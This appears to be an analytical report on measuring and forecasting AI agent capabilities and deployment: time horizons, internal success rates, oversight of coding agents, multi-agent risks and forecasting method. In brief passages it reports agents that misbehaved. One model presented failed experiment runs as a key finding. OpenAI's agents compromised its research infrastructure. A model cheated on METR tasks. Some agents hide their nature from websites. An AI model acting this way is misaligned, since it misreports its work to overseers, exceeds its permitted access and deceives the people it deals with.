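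Differences this large make the trend harder to interpret. If researchers delegated these two kinds of job in equal numbers, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the total, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the gain. Still, the rate roughly doubled in one length band and nearly tripled in the other within seven months, and only a very large change in delegation would produce all of that increase.

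### Work that no program can grade

The research group Epoch AI gave agents some of its own staff's work and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best performers were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that they met an average of 65% of the items on Epoch's marking scheme. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent.

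A score of 65% can overstate how close agents are to doing dependable work. Hong and colleagues point out that the items an agent meets may be the easy ones, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A checking program might have passed this work because the experiment ran and produced numbers, but recognizing that the result was worthless required understanding the experiment's purpose.

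Epoch later repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

The exercise is biased towards failure because Epoch removes tasks that agents have mastered. Before the October results, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The verdict that no model passed does not reflect this progress. The tasks are also few and come from a single employer, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would fail elsewhere.

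METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that test judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit the theory that agents improve fastest where a program can check the answer during training. They are weaker evidence than the coding results, because what counts as a useful evaluation depends on expert opinion, and a low score could partly reflect METR's high standards for its own speciality.

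OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report had similar complaints, criticising the agents' research judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's Codex agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Agents seem to be contributing more to ideas, although nobody has a good measure of how much.

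### MirrorCode and precisely specified work

Agents do far better on large projects when the goal is exact. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch and METR, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

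This would be nearly impossible if agents couldn't correct their errors. To succeed in half its attempts at a project of 5,000 steps, an agent can leave an uncorrected mistake in only about one step in 7,200. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, it must catch and repair almost 99% of those mistakes. MirrorCode makes this feasible because the original program defines what the copy should do. If the two produce different outputs from the same input, the copy has a bug, so finding it requires no judgement.

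METR found the same pattern more widely. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks in reimplementing software, finding security vulnerabilities and optimising code, where progress is easy to verify. They were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement or predicting what an adversary would do.

Some ordinary work resembles MirrorCode. Rewriting an old payroll system in a modern language is a large job with an exact goal, since the new system must calculate the same pay as the old one. Deciding whether the company needs a different payroll system is a much shorter job, but an agent may do it worse. A firm that knows what to test for could sometimes make its work more like the payroll rewrite by writing thorough tests before delegating it.

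### Are real-world horizons a hundred times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do because they extrapolate from automatically scored benchmarks, which favour clearly defined tasks over messy real work. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work to estimate an 80% horizon at each company, then compared the estimates with the horizons that benchmarks and forecasts implied.

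| Horizon at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the benchmark scores of matching models | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |
| Estimated for the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times longer | 177 times longer |

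Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. As a rough check, fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two October success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The fit extrapolates a long way down from tasks of two hours or more, but it suggests that Naam's estimate is about the right size.

The meaning of the ratios is less clear, because the two kinds of horizon measure different things. METR times people who are new to a problem. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would take, and if that estimate is for a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's recruits much longer. OpenAI's figures also count human intervention against the agent, even if the agent only needed a fact missing from the researcher's request, whereas benchmark tasks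 come with full instructions. Both differences make the internal horizon look shorter even when the agents are equally skilled, though a deployer would still have to deal with incomplete requests.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and this could bias the figures in either direction. If they delegate only tasks they expect an agent to complete, the success rate overstates its ability. But a failed attempt may waste little of their time, which gives them reason to try tasks an agent will probably fail, and to try harder ones as agents improve. OpenAI's September post describes researchers delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length doesn't fully correct for this, since a three-hour task in October could be harder than one in March, in which case the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

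Naam discusses three further objections in an addendum. One is that some real tasks are impossible, for example because the data doesn't exist or the idea behind the experiment is wrong. METR's suite should contain few of these, as people have completed most of its tasks. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's slope, this makes the 80% horizon about 5.5 times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter. If 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. We can't tell from the success rates alone how many tasks are impossible, so this objection could explain a little of the gap or a large part of it.

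The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. Naam takes scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and converts them into METR horizons. METR's 80% horizons have typically been about one-fifth of its 50% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, or over three working weeks. Press accounts of METR's November update put recent models at about one working week. If that is a 50% horizon, the corresponding 80% horizon is about 8 hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times. That is close to the figure Naam gets for matching models, and it is safer to quote.

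The remaining objection is that Anthropic, which Naam's comparison mostly leaves out, might be far ahead of both companies. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the obvious source of better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to The Rundown AI, METR did publish one overall estimate, that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving about 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate doesn't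 measure how well the models do ordinary work.

A lead large enough to close the gap is implausible in any case. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with a horizon 33 times longer is about a year and a half ahead. In October, Mantell and Stewart ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first on Epoch's index, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models both fell short on Epoch's staff tasks.

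The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. The curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. A 40-hour week is 18 times as long as that, and 40 times as long as the 80% horizon.

The choice of reliability threshold matters even more for growth. Naam finds the gap widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Fitting the same kind of curve to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. From March to October, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced 3.8-fold growth. Real work inside OpenAI therefore lagged the benchmark trend moderately at 50% and far more at 80%. The 80% figures are less certain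 because they lie far outside the data, but they raise the same concern as Naam's, that agents are becoming able to do longer jobs faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones.

Naam is right that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to ordinary research work, and a gap of a factor of several tens at 80% success is plausible for late 2026. The ratios above 100 depend on comparing real work with an extrapolation or a fictional scenario. To predict what agents will do in a workplace, forecasters should start from success rates in similar workplaces, where these exist, and use the benchmark trend mainly to judge how fast those rates might rise.

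### When a 46% success rate is enough

Agents that fail on half of their longer tasks can still be valuable. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI surveyed 101 people for its November report, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but researchers were also using agents heavily, at a median of $2,400 a day at list prices.

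An agent's value depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent finishes a three-hour task correctly 46% of the time, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand whenever it fails. If checking takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends an average of 117 minutes on the task instead of 180. If checking takes more than 83 minutes, the researcher would save time by working without the agent. Monitoring a training run is likely to be worth delegating, because a person can often confirm a reported fault quickly, but a research plan may take nearly as long to evaluate properly as to write.

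This assumes that the researcher catches every failure. If one failure in five gets past the check, 19% of the work the researcher accepts is wrong. To bring that share below 1% without a better agent, the researcher would have to catch more than 99% of failures.

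## How agents are deployed and how much freedom they are given

An agent's freedom depends on several decisions that deployers and users make separately. They decide what the agent can access (files, money, passwords), which actions need a person's approval, how long it may run before someone looks at the result, how many agents run at once, and whether the agent interacts with other organisations' agents.

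A forecaster can estimate the chance of each decision separately. For example, the question "Will agents do companies' purchasing by the end of 2028?" involves at least two decisions by companies: whether to give agents a means of payment, and whether to let them spend without approval. A forecaster who gives the first a 70% chance, and the second a 30% chance if the first happens, should put the chance of unapproved purchasing at 21%.

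The table shows how these decisions typically look in four kinds of deployment.

| | Coding agents | Agents inside AI companies | Personal agents | Agents working across organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Project files and a command line | Research code, experiments, computing power | A browser, the user's accounts, sometimes payment | A narrow set of documents or records |
| Approval | From every step to none | People set priorities and decide what to scale up | Often only for logins and payments | Strict limits set in advance |
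| Duration | Usually under a minute per turn, occasionally most of an hour | Up to tasks that would take a person days | Until the errand is finished | One query or document at a time |
| Number | One, sometimes with workers | Often several per researcher | Usually one | Few today, potentially very many |
| Contact with outside agents | Rare | Rare | Beginning, through customer service | The purpose of the deployment |

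### Coding agents

Some of the best public data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with about a million tool requests from agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

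That growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Its own staff's sessions also suggest this. From August to December 2025, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. But turn length is a poor measure of trust, because a faster model shortens the turn and a harder job lengthens it, even if the user's trust in the agent stays the same.

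Supervision also varied with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

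For the agents built by other companies, 73% of tool requests appeared to involve a person in some way. The true figure is probably lower, because Claude classified the requests and sometimes misclassified them as involving a person. People were involved in 87% of requests on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler, where the larger number of steps makes approving each one less practical.

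About 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A single job can contain hundreds of actions. An agent that took 500 would take four it couldn't undo if 0.8% of them were irreversible, though such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

All these figures predate Claude Code's change of default in August 2026, so automatic approval is almost certainly more common now.

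### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies' own researchers give agents more work than almost anyone else does. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time, for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per working day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time.

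The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, estimates the recent growth rate in its title. OpenAI's November report gives a median of $2,400, two doublings above the August figure, which is broadly in line with this estimate. These sums measure how much text the models process, so they count agents that repeat each other's mistakes as much as agents that make progress.

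Researchers let agents carry out much of their work but still direct most of it themselves. People set the research priorities and decide which systems to scale, pause or deploy, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. Agents now do some of the work that colleagues used to do for each other. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

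OpenAI's account also shows how quickly a company can restrict its agents. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran their training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it moved its Astra model into more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59% the following week, but computing for other models rose enough to replace about 85% of the loss, so a forecaster who tracked only total activity would have missed a major restriction.

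### Personal agents that buy and correspond

A personal agent might book a table, answer email or order groceries through its user's accounts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail 30 prominent agents that were available at the end of 2025, including both personal and business products. The researchers used public documents and developers' replies and did not test the agents themselves.

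On Feng and colleagues' five-level autonomy scale, ordinary chat assistants operate at levels 1 to 3, while agents that control a web browser operate at levels 4 and 5. Companies give agents different amounts of freedom even for similar tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as making a purchase, while Perplexity's Comet browser continues without asking once the user has given it a task. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain this, since almost every agent in the Index runs on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

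People and websites often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose this by default. Six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests, which lets websites confirm their source. Amazon threatened legal action over the failure of Perplexity's Comet to identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, and so needn't obey the files websites use to tell automated visitors to stay out.

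Developers publish little that would help an outsider judge these choices. The AI Agent Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries. According to its website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model. Four agents that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them. Some of these tests and stop controls may exist without being documented, and the Index is now almost a year old. Still, for many products, the public record doesn't provide a starting point for a forecast about approvals.

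Personal agents may also gain freedom faster than business ones. Reid and colleagues point out that someone who installs OpenClaw or Hermes, two agents designed for open-ended requests, doesn't need permission from a compliance department. The need for approval slows companies down, but individuals can go ahead whether or not they have thought about the risk.

### Agents that meet other organisations' agents

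Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the rules that bind all their agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can stop or rewrite any of them. Agents that a company runs on its own customer database would belong here. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules, but each controls only its own agents. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no common authority, and each has to verify the others or distrust them.

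An organisation moves from one tier to another by choosing where its agents operate, which requires no new capability. The move also leaves the organisation able to fix fewer problems. A company can correct its own agent, but it needs the marketplace's help with a competitor's agent and may have no recourse against an anonymous one.

In mid-2026 most companies were staying in the first tier or moving cautiously beyond it. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mainly used agents internally, where a person or a program could check the output. Their customer-facing agents did narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook, and refused questions when they found no relevant source. Software for closer contact between agents already exists. Six of the 30 agents in the Index, all of them business platforms, supported a common protocol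 for communicating with other agents.

Companies may first encounter unknown agents through their customers. Consumers' agents have started to appear as "users" of companies' services, so a company that opens a customer-service agent to the public can end up dealing with unknown agents without having decided to.

Some failures happen only when agents interact. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent misreads a stock file and orders 10,000 units instead of 1,000. The wholesaler's agent treats the order as real demand and orders more from the manufacturer, whose agent raises its prices. Within minutes, other retailers' agents start buying early to beat the increase. Every agent after the first has responded sensibly to the information it received, and no company has the full record of what happened. Reid and colleagues warn that such cascades can spread faster than people can intervene, and that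 some bad outcomes are not the fault of any single agent.

Copies of the same agent can also fail together. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day, and the mistakes are independent, it can expect about ten a day and almost never more than 25. If the mistakes all come from a shared flaw that appears on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but the company sees none for months and then 1,000 at once. A human workforce rarely fails like this. Because many products depend on the same few model families, the same flaw could also affect agents at unrelated companies.

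These arguments rest mostly on how the systems work. Companies have connected too few agents across organisations for anyone to know how often such failures happen.

### How many people use agents, and how many agents could run

Adoption surveys mostly measure the use of AI in general. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and over 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email counts as a user in both surveys, so neither measures how many people delegate work to agents.

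Agents are used most heavily in programming. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool requests in Anthropic's autonomy study, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

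The hardware capacity for running agents is growing faster than most of these adoption figures. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates from chip sales and performance data that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

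In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated that the chips produced over the next two years could run enough agents on today's best models to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 standard working weeks, so matching those hours would take roughly 33 million to 167 million agents.

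These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and Li and Bye say the main uncertainty is whether there will be enough demand. A few months earlier, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for model output was apparently growing much faster than supply. Both could be right at different times. While capacity is scarce, price limits how many agents people run. If the new chips end the shortage, the limit will be how much work people are ready to give agents.

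### Why output grows more slowly than ability

Agents can speed up one stage of a job without speeding up the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this for software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps on four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

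Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. Economists' standard formula shows how strong a limit this is:

output = (a × A⁻³ + (1 − a) × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is AI effort, H is human effort, both start at 1, and a is the weight on AI. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. As a rough illustration, coding activity can stand for AI effort. If it rises by 180%, to 2.8, while human effort stays at 1, a weight of about 0.57 gives the 30% rise in output found in the study. With that weight and no change in human effort, even unlimited coding would raise output by only 32%. Combining the 180% rise in coding with a 20% rise in human effort would raise output by 54%.

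Once coding is this much faster, further improvements in coding agents add very little unless something else changes. A company could hire more reviewers or let agents review code too. Using agents would replace some human effort with AI effort, which changes the formula. Whether to do this depends as much on the company's approval rules as on what the agents can do. Handing review to agents is also easier for code than for most work, because tests can catch many errors before release.

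Total app usage is less informative than the number of releases. People have limited time to spend on apps, and a program that a company writes for its own accounts department will never appear in a marketplace.

The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted limited their customer-facing agents because they worried about their reputations and because some, such as financial companies, had to satisfy regulators. These limits made the agents less able to solve unusual problems.

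### How quickly will approvals disappear?

One view is that the speed of organisational change will determine how quickly agents are deployed. Companies have to rearrange jobs, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy their regulators, and better models do little to speed this up. The gap between code and releases supports this view, as does the caution of the firms in Reid and colleagues' study.

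The opposing view is that competition will quickly lead firms to stop requiring approvals. A firm whose agents wait for approval will be slower than a rival whose agents don't, and users will prefer products that interrupt them less. So far, coding agents have moved in this direction. A researcher who has to supervise 25 hours of agent time in an eight-hour day can also hardly approve every step.

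The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can stop requiring approvals long before its output rises much. The views differ most over actions that affect outsiders or cost money, where a mistake is harder to undo than a bad edit to a file.

The best indicator for the organisational view is how much releases grow relative to coding activity. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases increased about a sixth as much as coding did. If that fraction stays low as agents improve, the human stages are still the constraint. If it rises sharply within a year or two, companies are adapting faster than this view implies.

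The main test of the competitive view is whether human approval remains the default for purchases and outgoing messages. If ChatGPT Agent and similar products stop asking for approval at checkout, or business platforms let agents write to customers unreviewed by default, competitive pressure is outweighing caution where the case for caution is strongest. Claude Code's change of default is only a partial precedent, because Anthropic replaced the human approvals with an automatic check.

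## How to put a probability on a future agent capability

Before putting a probability on a future capability, a forecaster has to turn it into a question that people who disagree now would answer the same way later. Nobody can check the common prediction that agents will soon do a month's work on their own, because it leaves out which agents, what kind of work, how often they have to succeed, and the date.

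### Writing the question

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call resolution criteria the "backbone" of a question, since they determine how and when it resolves. Moderators who use Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* look for absolute dates in place of phrases such as "in this century", and check who has the authority to decide the answer. By these standards, the prediction could become:

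> By 31 March 2028, will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for an AI model that its developer released to the public by 5 December 2027?

A month's work here means four 40-hour weeks. The gap between the two dates gives METR time to evaluate models that come out just before the deadline.

The resolution criteria have to name the scoring rule, because it can decide the answer. With a 160-hour threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced a yes or a no depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" among the common failures. A yes based on that model's upper estimate would be a good example, because the estimate went far beyond METR's longest task. The criteria could exclude any estimate that METR labels unreliable.

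Sources also change. METR says a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the question should specify whether later corrections count. METR might also replace its tasks. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows for this by accepting a new suite if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as hard as old tasks of the same length.

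If METR publishes no usable figure, the question could resolve no, or the organisers could annul it and score nobody. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, as well as an earlier question about METR's tasks, romeodean's *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* (2024). The risk of annulment grows with the time to the deadline, because the source may cease to exist before then. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends fall-back criteria for that case. The example question's fall-back is to resolve no if there is no figure.

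Even a well-written question is only a substitute for the original claim. If the answer were yes, we still wouldn't know whether agents can do a month of somebody's job. A question about success rates inside OpenAI would be closer to real work, but its answer would depend on OpenAI's own classifier and on whether the company kept publishing the results.

### Ability, release, use and effect

Forecasters often conflate four events: a developer has an agent with some ability in its laboratory, the developer releases the agent, many people use it for that kind of work, and that use causes some effect, such as a fall in employment. The example question is about release, because METR publishes horizons for models once they are public. An unreleased model with a horizon of 500 hours wouldn't count. Anthropic's "deployment overhang" is a gap between release and use. Demirer and colleagues found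 a gap between use and effect, with coding activity growing much faster than software releases.

The probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(effect by this route) = P(ability) × P(release | ability) × P(wide use | release) × P(effect | wide use)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier events. Suppose the effect is a 10% fall in US programming jobs by the end of 2028. The probabilities below are illustrative.

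| Event by the end of 2028 | Probability, given the events above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A developer has an agent with a 160-hour horizon | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A developer releases one to the public | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| A tenth of US software firms give such agents month-long projects | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| US programming jobs fall by 10% as a result | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Someone who gives the ability a 90% chance therefore ends with a 9% chance that it leads to the fall in jobs. Jobs could also fall for other reasons, such as a recession. If the chance of that is 5% when the chain stops before wide use, the total chance of the fall is about 13%.

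Forecasters can easily forget the conditions and estimate each event separately, which would give about 0.90, 0.77, 0.31 and 0.13. Multiplying those gives less than 3%, which is far too low because the later numbers already include the chance that the earlier events don't happen. The events also share a deadline, so if release comes late in 2028, firms will have little time to adopt the agent and the 0.40 should be lower.

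### A worked forecast

If the best public model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on 5 December 2026, reaching 160 hours within 12 months takes two doublings, so the doubling time must be six months or less. The 40-hour figure is illustrative and close to the working week in press accounts of METR's November update.

The November estimate of 3.6 months can serve as the median for next year's doubling time. The forecaster also needs a spread. Doubling times can't be negative, and errors in them are more naturally ratios than differences, so it makes sense to put a bell curve on their logarithm. A standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms means about a two-thirds chance that the doubling time falls between 2.4 and 5.4 months. Then:

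P(doubling time ≤ 6 months) = Φ((ln 6 − ln 3.6) / 0.4) = Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.90

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its middle.

For a yes, METR must also publish a usable figure. METR doesn't promise to measure every leading model, and in mid-2026 its list of recent models without horizons included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing people on very long tasks is also expensive. Four attempts at one 160-hour task would take 640 hours of skilled work, or 16 working weeks. If the chance of no usable figure is 25%, the probability of a yes is 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.67.

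This multiplication assumes that METR is equally likely to publish whether or not agents reach the mark. Stronger agents are harder to measure, so the assumption makes the probability of a yes too high. If METR had a 70% chance of publishing a usable figure for agents past 160 hours, that probability would be 0.63.

If the organisers annulled the question whenever METR published nothing, the right answer would be 0.90 instead of 0.67. Two forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore report very different numbers if their questions have different rules for this case. A poll of METR staff quoted on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* avoided the problem by asking for probabilities assuming METR still reported something like today's measure.

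The assumptions also imply a median horizon of about 400 hours and a 10% chance of more than 1,900 hours, nearly a working year. A forecaster who finds this absurd should change the assumed median or spread, even though the question only concerns 160 hours. Traders on Manifold provide another check. They give about an 88% chance that METR's 2026 doubling time will be under six months, close to the 90% here, but only an 18% chance that it will be under three months, compared with 32% under the bell curve. Their question covers a different year, but it suggests that this forecast gives too much probability to very fast doubling times.

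The next table changes one assumption at a time. The alternative doubling times are METR's January 2026 estimates for three periods.

| Assumption changed | Chance of reaching 160 hours | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Median doubling time of 2.9 months (models since 2024) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Median doubling time of 4.3 months (models since 2023) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Median doubling time of 6.4 months (models since 2019) | 0.44 | 0.33 |
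| Log standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Log standard deviation of 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Starting horizon of 20 hours | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Starting horizon of 80 hours | over 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 5% chance of no usable figure | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 50% chance of no usable figure | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The median doubling time matters most, because using the long-run trend instead halves the probability. The chance of publication comes next. It has nothing to do with AI progress, and a forecaster could easily leave it out.

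The starting horizon matters less than it seems to. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human task times barely affect the doubling time, so if METR keeps those times, the published horizon still has to quadruple. If METR revises its method and today's best model drops to 20 hours on the new scale, the row for 20 hours applies.

### Reference classes and trend breaks

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a starting probability, or base rate. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a question can sensibly start with a one in three chance of yes.

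Metaculus prompts its own forecasting bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. For time horizons, the status quo is steady growth, and a horizon that stayed at 40 hours would be a sharp break with it. The better reference class is therefore past growth over 12 months, but the estimate depends on which period is used. At the old doubling time of seven months, horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year, just short of the fourfold growth that the question requires. In the year or so between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, they grew about twelvefold. METR's series covers only about seven years, too few to estimate the probability by counting the years in which horizons grew at least fourfold.

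Recent years are the better guide if the causes of the faster progress persist. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the faster pace partly to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. The November estimate of 3.6 months shows little sign of that slowdown so far. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) instead expect growth to accelerate, because AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI.

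A forecaster can include both possibilities by averaging over scenarios. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the current trend continues, a 20% chance of a return to seven-month doublings, and a 10% chance of a speed-up to 2.4 months. With the same spread in each scenario, the chances of reaching 160 hours are 0.90, 0.35 and 0.99:

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80

Allowing for a missing figure brings the chance of a yes to 0.60. The speed-up adds less than one percentage point, because a yes was already likely without it. The speed-up would matter far more for a question about 2,000 hours.

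The timing of a slowdown also matters. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for half a year and every seven months after that, they would still reach about 230 hours. The slowdown would have to begin within roughly the first two months to keep the horizon below 160 hours. Doublings beyond 40 hours may also differ in difficulty from earlier ones, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length.

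### Fat tails

Large surprises are extremely rare under a bell curve. A forecaster who isn't sure the model is right can use a fat-tailed distribution, which gives such surprises a higher probability. Replacing the bell curve with a common fat-tailed alternative (Student's t with three degrees of freedom and the same scale) only lowers the chance of reaching 160 hours from 0.90 to 0.85.

The difference is much larger for extreme outcomes. The chance that the doubling time exceeds a year, which would keep the horizon below 80 hours, is about 1 in 770 on the bell curve and about 1 in 35 on the fat-tailed curve. The shape of the distribution therefore matters more to someone planning for a sudden stall, or for agents with horizons of several years, than to someone who only needs the probability of an outcome near the middle.

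### Updating on a new model

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, use it in odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

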